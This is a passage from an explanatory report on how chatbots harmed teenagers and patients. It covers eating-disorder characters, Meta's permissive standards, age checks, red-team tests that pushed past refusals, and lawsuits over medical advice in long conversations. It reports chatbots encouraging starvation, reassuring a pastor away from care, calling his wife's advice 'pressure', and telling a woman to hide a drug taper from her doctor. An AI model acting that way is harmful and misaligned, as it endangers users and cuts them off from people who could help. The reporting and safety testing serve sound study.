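In the Florida and Texas cases, the harmful replies came up in the course of a story, but some characters on the same site were dangerous by design. In November 2024, Futurism reported that Character.AI hosted characters that encouraged disordered eating. *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author, says there were dozens, many presented as wellness or weight-loss coaches. They recommended starvation diets and excessive exercise. One dismissed doctors as ignorant about eating disorders and added, "I can fix you, you just have to trust me."

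A model that follows such a character's description is working as designed, so training it to play characters more faithfully would make the advice worse. The character's creator in effect writes part of the system prompt, and the deployer publishes it. Checking descriptions before publication would catch the obvious cases, but a creator can avoid the word "anorexia", so the deployer also needs to test what the character writes when a teenager asks it for help.

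### Meta's internal rules

Meta's characters on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp raised a different problem, because its own written standards allowed some of the behaviour. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. It allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

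The standards' examples of acceptable answers also included one telling a user that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. The document described the claim as false but allowed it because no policy required the information to be true.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations. But raters and engineers work from written standards, so they are not supposed to correct an answer that the standards mark as acceptable, even one that any parent would object to.

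Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and direct them to expert help for self-harm and disordered eating. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension would also cover users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as under 18.

### Stated and estimated ages

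Rules for minors work only if the product can identify them. An early failure involved Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology and took too little account of age. In March 2023, a month after its launch, Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, posed as a 13-year-old girl planning a trip with a man 18 years older whom she had met on the app. My AI responded positively to the plan, with a general reminder to be careful. When Raskin, as the girl, wrote that she expected to have sex for the first time, the chatbot suggested ways to make the occasion romantic.

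The conversation included both the girl's age and the man's, and a school nurse who heard them would have called child protection. The same tips would have been unremarkable for an adult couple. The evidence is screenshots from a campaign group, but Geoffrey Fowler, then a columnist at The Washington Post, found a similar fault when he posed as a 15-year-old and received advice on hiding the smell of alcohol at a party.

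In April 2023 Snap said that My AI would take account of the birth date on the user's account, even if the user never mentioned an age. This helps only if the date is true, and a 12-year-old who wants an account or a 16-year-old who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to enter an earlier year. According to CBS News, ChatGPT users in August 2025 could open a limited guest account without entering an age.

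Companies have therefore begun to estimate users' ages. OpenAI uses a machine learning model that estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses the product, and what they talk about, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Such a model typically produces a probability that the user is a minor, and the company chooses how high that probability must be before it treats the user as one.

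Wherever a company sets the threshold for treating a user as under 18, it will misclassify some people. A person who asks about quadratic equations at four in the afternoon could be a pupil or a maths teacher. A low threshold puts the teacher in the restricted version until she proves her age, which may mean sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. If the threshold is high, the pupil gets the adult version, without the teenage safeguards. OpenAI has said it will use the under-18 version when it is unsure.

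In the Institute's tests in 2026, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This is probably because the language model that writes the answers is separate from the program that sets the account type. OpenAI has some reason not to rely on a single sentence, since people joke and quote others. But adults gain little by pretending to be 13, so a repeated statement like this should at least put the account in the restricted version until the user confirms an age. Testers may use an account differently from real teenagers, and the tests did not measure how often the program misses minors among ordinary users.

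### Testers with a list of questions

Before OpenAI introduced parental controls, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how ChatGPT treated users who gave a teenage birth date. For *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, its researchers opened three ordinary accounts as invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers used 20 prepared prompts on each account and could follow up on ChatGPT's suggestions, for up to two hours of conversation per account.

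The prompts ranged from plainly dangerous requests, such as for starvation diets or ways to hide an eating disorder, to questions any teenager might ask, including one about foods that relieve stress. Researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second person checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. The researchers also sent the same prompts directly to GPT-4o, in the test that produced the overall figure of 53%, and only 36 led to a harmful answer at least once. The Center suggests that ChatGPT's system prompt may have made the app more compliant. It is at least as likely that the app gave more harmful answers because the researchers argued with its refusals and earlier messages could influence later answers.

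Each prompt was sent 20 times, and the harmful answers, 53% of the total, all came from 36 of the 60 prompts. Of the answers to those 36 prompts, 89% were harmful. Chance therefore played a fairly small part. For most questions the model either had a working safeguard or did not, and a developer could find the gaps by asking each question a few times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found the highest rate, 66%, for eating disorder prompts. Nearly half of the harmful answers (47%) also offered a follow-up.

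The 53% does not measure how often teenagers get harmful answers, because the testers were looking for such answers. Only one of the 60 prompts gave an age, though several mentioned school or parents, and the direct connection did not supply a birth date from an account. The app test is better evidence of how ChatGPT responds to a user's age, because the account included a birth date, which ChatGPT appeared to ignore. MyNorthwest's *Tech Talk* reported that a radio newsroom confirmed some of the findings in its own test of ChatGPT. OpenAI told CBS News that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal thoughts to professionals or trusted people, and that it was developing better tools to detect distress.

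Researchers at Northeastern University later found that eight popular chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, needed little prompting to give detailed advice on illicit drugs and on avoiding food, even to a fictional minor, according to Northeastern Global News.

### Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, manage some settings and receive an alert in a limited range of high-risk situations. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings for accounts it knows or believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. This added alerts about eating disorders and a sensitive-content filter that teenagers cannot turn off.

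OpenAI's rules for its models now prohibit first-person sexual or violent role-play with minors, even if it is not graphic. The model should not use romantic language, claim to have feelings or encourage emotional dependence. If the model isn't playing a lover, it doesn't have to break character to give a warning.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, and ran the same prompts again after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The new version still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers judged necessary, and it still talked like a friend when they treated it as a person. The Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, and its director, Tom Siegel, advised teenagers not to use it, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens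 has special safeguards* (2026). Some of the Institute's funding comes from companies whose products it tests.

The alerts to parents did worst. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Fowler now works with the Institute, so his account is not independent of its findings. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts, and the Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a user's history than on how serious a message is.

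*오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that a link between parent and teenager takes several hours to become active. This would explain the silence on new accounts, and perhaps also the alerts on old ones, if those had been linked for longer. Testers could check this by linking new accounts, waiting two days and then sending the same messages. If OpenAI is right, the alerts may work better than the test suggests, but a parent who sets up the link during a bad evening has no protection that night. The delay does not explain the missed referrals, because referrals appear in the chat and don't depend on a link to a parent.

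Even a prompt alert reaches only some families. Common Sense Media points out that parents have to know about the controls, take the time to link the accounts and get the teenager's agreement. An alert may also be the wrong response for a teenager whose trouble is at home, since it could go to the person she fears.

### Young people who benefit

Some young people say that companions help them. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them credited it with halting suicidal thoughts. The students were adults who had used the app for at least a month, so the study missed anyone who had tried it and stopped, and it had no comparison group. The 30 accounts still deserve attention. In experiments with adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an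 AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term.

The evidence for teenagers is thinner and self-reported. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 39% of those who used companions said they had applied social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion. A shy 15-year-old might rehearse asking a classmate to the cinema or telling his father that he has failed an exam. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors ended this use along with the harmful ones. OpenAI's rules would still let ChatGPT play the father in such a rehearsal, but not a romantic partner.

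## Health and drug advice in long conversations

People also form long relationships with chatbots that don't play a character. Many ask ChatGPT about the same illness or medicine for months. Since August 2025, users and families have sued OpenAI over such conversations, and some allege that ChatGPT answered cautiously at first but later managed the user's treatment.

### How one answer shapes the next

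Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she feels dizzy when she stands up. Its first answer lists dehydration, low blood pressure, an inner ear problem and some rarer causes, and suggests seeing a doctor if the dizziness continues. She replies that mornings are worse, and the second answer names low blood pressure as the most likely cause. The conversation now contains a diagnosis, and the model's third answer is more likely to build on it than to withdraw it. By the thirtieth message, the phrase "your low blood pressure" may appear 20 times, although nobody has examined her.

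Doctors also tend to stick with their first impressions, but a test result or a colleague may correct them. The chatbot has only the woman's reports, and by now she probably describes each new symptom as part of the condition the chatbot named.

Warnings can become less frequent in a similar way. If she has said that her doctor was no help, another suggestion to see one looks unhelpful, and each answer without a warning makes the next one more likely to omit it. The system prompt also becomes a smaller share of the text. A 1,000-word prompt is half of the text when the conversation is equally long, but 2% when the conversation reaches 50,000 words. The model can still follow the prompt, but far more of the text now favors a different response. In a very long conversation, the product may also drop the early message that listed other possible causes.

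Starting a new chat used to clear what was said in the earlier one. With a memory feature, a saved note such as "has low blood pressure" can carry a conclusion into the next chat without the doubts about it. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on past conversations without the user asking it to remember anything.

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the point the next day in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI did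 not say how many messages it takes for the safeguards to weaken or how often this happens.

### Measuring the effect

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025), the best-known study of long conversations, measured accuracy rather than safety. It tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, with the details either given in one message or spread over several. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when the details arrived gradually. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily, even after they had received the missing facts. None of the tasks was medical, but patients also describe their symptoms gradually.

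*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested safety more directly, in mental health conversations of up to 20 rounds between three models and 50 invented patients. The models first crossed a safety boundary after about nine rounds on average when the patients followed a fixed progression, and after fewer than five when the patients adapted to the replies. The most common breach was a promise of certainty or no risk. Because the patients also pressed harder as the conversation went on, the test can't separate the effect of length from that of pressure. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to put the same dangerous question to a model after three harmless messages and after 300.

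A chatbot's memory of a user can also make it more likely to agree with them. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without that background. Agreement increased most when models were given a memory profile of the user, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This tendency makes a model a poor source of second opinions, though the sample was small and the effect varied between models.

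### A pastor in a recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, covers 13 months of his conversations with GPT-4o. His lawyers chose the passages, and everything that follows is alleged.

Winters had been unwell since 2022, and several doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 doctors diagnosed him with an overgrowth of bacteria in the small intestine and chronic inflammation of the prostate. He began using ChatGPT that June, mostly for geography, politics and Bible study, and occasionally asked it general questions about his conditions. When he asked on 16 October 2024 why the top of his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him to consult a healthcare provider.

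In February 2025 he asked about a result from a PSA test, a blood test that doctors also use to look for prostate cancer. ChatGPT answered that such a level was "not typically expected" with his type of prostate inflammation. It asked whether the result was his own and offered to help with a treatment plan, but did not advise him to see a doctor. He accepted further offers, and ChatGPT wrote a three-step plan of diet changes, supplements and relaxation. In March it added a timetable for taking the supplements.

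Winters suddenly became dizzy at home on 4 June. ChatGPT interpreted the blood pressure readings he typed in and mentioned a neurologist only in passing. Four days later he was so dizzy that he had to break off a sermon. Emergency staff came to the church and judged him stable. ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure and heart rate. It told him he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend.

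He took leave from the church and spent most of his time in a recliner, which ChatGPT told him was the right thing to do. On 10 June he had to crawl to the bathroom. From the floor, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing the distance back to the chair, and it gave him instructions for getting there instead of telling him to call for help. In late June or early July, it told him that his condition would not count as serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

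Hours before the emergency, he told ChatGPT that his groin was tender. It attributed the tenderness to his long-standing gut and pelvic trouble and called it "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July 2025 he called an ambulance because he had chest pain and shortness of breath. He had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. His doctors concluded that it had developed because he had moved so little. One wrote in his notes, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia".

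Clots that reach the lungs usually form in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis, so most clinicians would look for a clot if a man who had barely moved for five weeks developed tenderness in his groin. By then, though, the conversation contained weeks of text describing Winters's symptoms as signs of a nervous system "recalibrating", and the new symptom fitted easily into that explanation. His Bible study seems to have influenced the answers too. ChatGPT began to write like a preacher, telling him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". Winters trusted this language, which probably made the medical advice harder for him to question.

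The day after the embolism, according to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. When he replied that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it called her advice "pressure" that might not be safe for him.

Even by his own account, the cause of the clots is uncertain. His doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused the dizziness in June. If so, the first clots formed before he started resting in the recliner, so resting there did not cause them. The reassurance would then be worse, because a scan in June might have found the clots. The emergency staff at the church would also have missed them. Without any advice, he might still have stayed in the chair if he was too dizzy to stand, but he would have been more likely to see a doctor.

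The complaint includes a graph comparing Winters's requests for advice with ChatGPT's suggestions to see a professional, and asserts that the suggestions disappeared. This is slightly overstated, since in June ChatGPT still mentioned the neurologist and taking medicines "with a skilled provider". The length of his use may not be the only reason warnings became rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested successive models with standalone medical questions in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models but in under 1% from 2025 models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times while Winters was using it, so a new user in June 2025 might also have received few warnings.

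An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, diagnosis or treatment, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). If the quoted messages are accurate, ChatGPT gave Winters the opposite impression for months, in messages far more detailed than any general notice.

### The death of Sam Nelson

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that the Winters case is the first known lawsuit seeking to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on whether advice on combining drugs counts as medical, because the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian student, had sued OpenAI over such advice two months earlier.

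Nelson died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents' lawyers say ChatGPT had encouraged him towards riskier behaviour for months (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*). On the day he died, it allegedly "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). A toxicology report found both drugs and alcohol (Particle.news, *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*). Sedatives and alcohol both slow breathing, and together they can stop it. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT did not urge him to get urgent care.

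His parents say ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs. According to PPC Land (2026), they say this changed with the launch of GPT-4o and new instructions for its behaviour, and they allege that OpenAI removed safety measures to keep users engaged. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* (Ticong, 2026) reports that they also claim the answers built on earlier conversations. A new model and a growing record of his drug use are different causes and need different remedies. If the new model was at fault, it would have given the same answers to someone without that history. OpenAI could test this by asking it his questions without the earlier conversations.

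OpenAI replied that Nelson's chats were with an older version of ChatGPT, no longer publicly available, and that clinicians have helped design the current safeguards.

### Bowen Wan and David Rosenthal

Bowen Wan, a woman in Seattle with epilepsy, had taken the anti-seizure medicine lamotrigine for several years. She was about to lose her job and feared that trouble with her memory and speech would keep her from finding another, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports her family's allegation that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and later sped it up. She had seizures and other symptoms. ChatGPT allegedly described these as part of her recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died on 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the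 cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Her parents sued in California on 27 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the tapering schedule as central to their case. The New York Times found in the chat logs that she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not.

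With so many messages, even a very good safeguard would probably fail at some point. Suppose ChatGPT gave the right referral 98% of the time and each answer was independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 158 answers would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁸ ≈ 96%

But we would expect only about three failures, so repetition alone can't explain a log in which most answers lacked a referral. Such deaths also occur in people who take their medicine as prescribed, so the logs don't prove that the taper killed her, although frequent seizures are a major risk factor.

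David Rosenthal, 39, from Washington state, also filed a lawsuit in October 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. If his account is right, his case suggests that the advice can turn dangerous in less than a year of chats.

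Correcting the chatbot may not help for long. Rita Chesterton of Pennsylvania, who sued OpenAI in March 2026, had used ChatGPT for work since 2023. In the summer of 2025 she began asking it about autism because her therapist had suggested she might be autistic. Redmond (2026), in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, reports her claim that she repeatedly told ChatGPT to stop ending its answers with questions and suggestions, but it kept going back to them. She had a psychotic episode that July, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced her delusions.

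### Adam Raine

OpenAI published its statement about long conversations on the day the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide in spring 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him when he wrote about his mental health. Winters makes a similar claim about his wife and church. In both accounts, the chatbot supported the user's feelings but also made the people who could have helped seem less worth listening to.

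The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls and automatically end any conversation that turns to methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). A separate classifier can apply the same rule to the first message and the thousandth, so an automatic stop does not depend on the model's judgement after hundreds of messages. But it also cuts off someone who may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, so what they see next on the screen is very important.

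### Newer models in long conversations

Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI's reply about Nelson is therefore accurate about the model. It is a weaker answer to Wan's parents, because she died the same month and may have been using a newer model.

OpenAI's own tests show improvement. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A model that already scored 95% could not improve by 50%, so the later tests must have been harder. OpenAI did not give the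 starting figures, so a 50% rise could mean that the share of safe answers went from 40% to 60% or from 64% to 96%.

The same update uses memory as a safeguard. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of worrying statements, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes. A false note that someone had been suicidal could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious, though OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how users rated ordinary chats.

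These summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Winters wanted to get better, Nelson's overdose was an accident and Wan was trying to keep her career, so a system limited to those dangers could have missed all three. A similar note for medical risks might read "stopping epilepsy medicine, reports seizures". It would be useful in every later chat and much easier to write than an assessment of someone's state of mind.

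### Testing ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, and it keeps its own memory. A chatbot that has read a patient's records could catch a dangerous interaction with a medicine the patient forgot to mention. But a wrong diagnosis could also stay in its memory. Both Winters and Nelson's parents have asked for a halt to the product.

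In its first widely reported independent test, ChatGPT Health under-rated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, which produced 960 answers. The product had to choose how urgently each patient needed care. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two for some patients with failing breathing or with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

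In some versions, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the odds of a different rating about 12 times as high, though the plausible range is wide, from about 4 to 37 times. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The result is especially relevant to long conversations, because a chatbot's earlier reassurance also plays down the symptoms and remains in the model's input at every later turn.

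The main objection to the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues is that it made the product pick one of four lettered options and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, repeated part of the test with five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one comparison, three models chose the emergency option at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. All five recognised diabetic ketoacidosis in every trial. OpenAI also said that the original test did not reflect how people typically use the product.

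The criticism is a strong reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But it does not show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and his co-authors used only 17 scenarios and tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health. Switching to natural messages also raised accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points overall. In both papers, the advice came at the start of a conversation, while Winters received his after a month of reassurance.

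### When members of the public ask

A user may not learn the right answer from a model even when the model can produce it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant read descriptions of medical situations, then named possible conditions and decided what kind of care to seek.

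| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using chatbots did no better than the comparison group on either measure. They often left out details that mattered, as patients do, and the models did not reliably ask for them. The models also mentioned several conditions, and participants did not always pick the right one. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

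The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or give up sooner. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is a reason for caution about tests that don't involve users, including both of the emergency tests above. One fix would be for chatbots to ask five standard questions before naming a condition, which would recover much of the information users leave out.

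### Help for patients and clinicians

The same GPT-4o model has helped clinicians avoid mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during a visit and alerted them to possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those clinicians. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. The tool worked from a clinician's notes on one visit, and the clinician could examine the patient and ignore a bad suggestion, whereas Winters had nobody who could do this.

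Patients can get some of the same protection by breaking up a long conversation. Laban and colleagues suggest starting again with all the known facts in a single message. For a health question, that means listing the symptoms, medicines and test results in a new chat with memory turned off, and leaving out any diagnosis that came from the chatbot. The new answer may still be wrong, but it won't be based on the chatbot's earlier mistakes. If the two answers differ, the patient has a good reason to see a doctor and can bring the list to the appointment.

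## What developers changed and whether it worked

Patients can start a new chat themselves, but companies control most of the safeguards. A general chatbot can't rely on a list of permitted ingredients, so developers have used broader remedies, from adding a line of small print to withdrawing a model.

### Warnings and terms of use

The simplest remedy is to tell people not to rely on the product. OpenAI and Microsoft both state that their chatbots are not mental health services, but *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) documents people using them for emotional support anyway. OpenAI also says its chatbot is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, yet the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness questions, including understanding lab results.

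A warning inside the answer is harder to miss, but Sharma and colleagues found that such warnings have almost disappeared. They asked 17 models 500 common health questions, three times each, and checked whether the answers explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional. The share that did fell steadily from 26.3% to under 1%, with 12.4% for models from 2023 and 7.5% for those from 2024.

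Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so these figures do not show that chatbots stopped giving it. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions. Developers also differed widely in 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

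Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, worded to reflect how serious the question is. They measured how often disclaimers appeared but did not test whether readers act on them. There is reason to doubt that they do, since nearly all the harmful answers in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2023 tests already came with a warning. A specific warning is probably more useful than a general one like "I am not a doctor," which patients already know. For example, "Stopping this medicine quickly can cause seizures" gives an epilepsy patient a reason to wait.

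### Training on clinicians' answers

Developers can also train the model to answer differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update for which more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, analysed the model's replies or rated them. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to wanted and unwanted behaviour and trained GPT-5 to follow them. In one example, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new reply takes the fear seriously, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people to contact.

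OpenAI measured the result in three ways.

| Area | Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Answers that followed the guides, rated by software | Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% before, 97% after | about 80% |

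The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with GPT-5 as it was in August 2025. The clinicians' ratings deserve the most weight because they don't depend on OpenAI's software. They show a substantial but far from complete improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model closely follows OpenAI's guide, but some experts would have written that guide differently.

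This remedy takes a lot of work, because each new subject needs its own guide and more of the clinicians' time. The October 2025 update didn't cover eating disorders, diet or medicines, so its results can't be applied to most of the harmful advice described so far.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

Older safety training mostly taught a model to decide whether to answer or decline. OpenAI now uses an approach it calls safe completion, which aims to help with as much of a request as is safe. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* describes the approach as an attempt to balance helpfulness and safety.

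Axios uses a diet of 500 calories a day as an example of a goal a chatbot should not support. If a chatbot refused a user's request for such a diet, the exchange would end and the user would probably look elsewhere. The chatbot could instead give a partial answer by declining to write the plan, explaining what so little food does to the heart and muscles, asking where the number came from and offering to help with regular meals.

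OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety document published with the model in September 2026, reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. The comparison was not specific to diet or health.

Partial answers are harder to check than refusals. In one test at Northeastern University, a chatbot suggested drinking water, breathing exercises and toothbrushing to suppress appetite, Northeastern Global News reports. Together these tips help someone with anorexia avoid a meal, but a check for dangerous content could easily miss this because each tip is harmless by itself.

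### Classifiers and false alarms

A developer can reserve special handling for people who seem to be at risk, using a classifier to find them. Suppose that 10,000 people each ask one diet question, and that 1% of them, or 100 people, are at risk of an eating disorder. A classifier that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag:

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 people at risk
- 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 people not at risk

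Only 90 of the 585 flagged users, or about 15%, are at risk. As with age estimation, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The other two rows below use invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |
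| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Low: catches 98%, wrongly flags 20% | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |

False alarms make up a much larger share of flagged messages when the problem is rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the middle setting, fewer than one in 500 flagged messages would be a real case. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

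Developers can reduce false alarms by running a slower, more careful check on only the flagged messages. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would still flag 81 of the 90 people at risk and about 25 of the 495 others. About three-quarters of the users still flagged would then be at risk. In practice, classifiers often misjudge the same messages, so the gain would be smaller.

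The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged users. It needs to be high if the product refuses to help them, but it can be low if the product only asks about their past eating.

Even a good classifier will miss some people who hide their illness or, as Pucci and colleagues note, give misleading information to stay anonymous. A developer could combine weak signs from several chats, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries for self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may extend that method to biology and cyber safety, but doesn't mention eating disorders or medicines.

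### Routing to another model

Developers can also send flagged messages to a different model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models take longer and cost more to run, so using them for every message would be wasteful.

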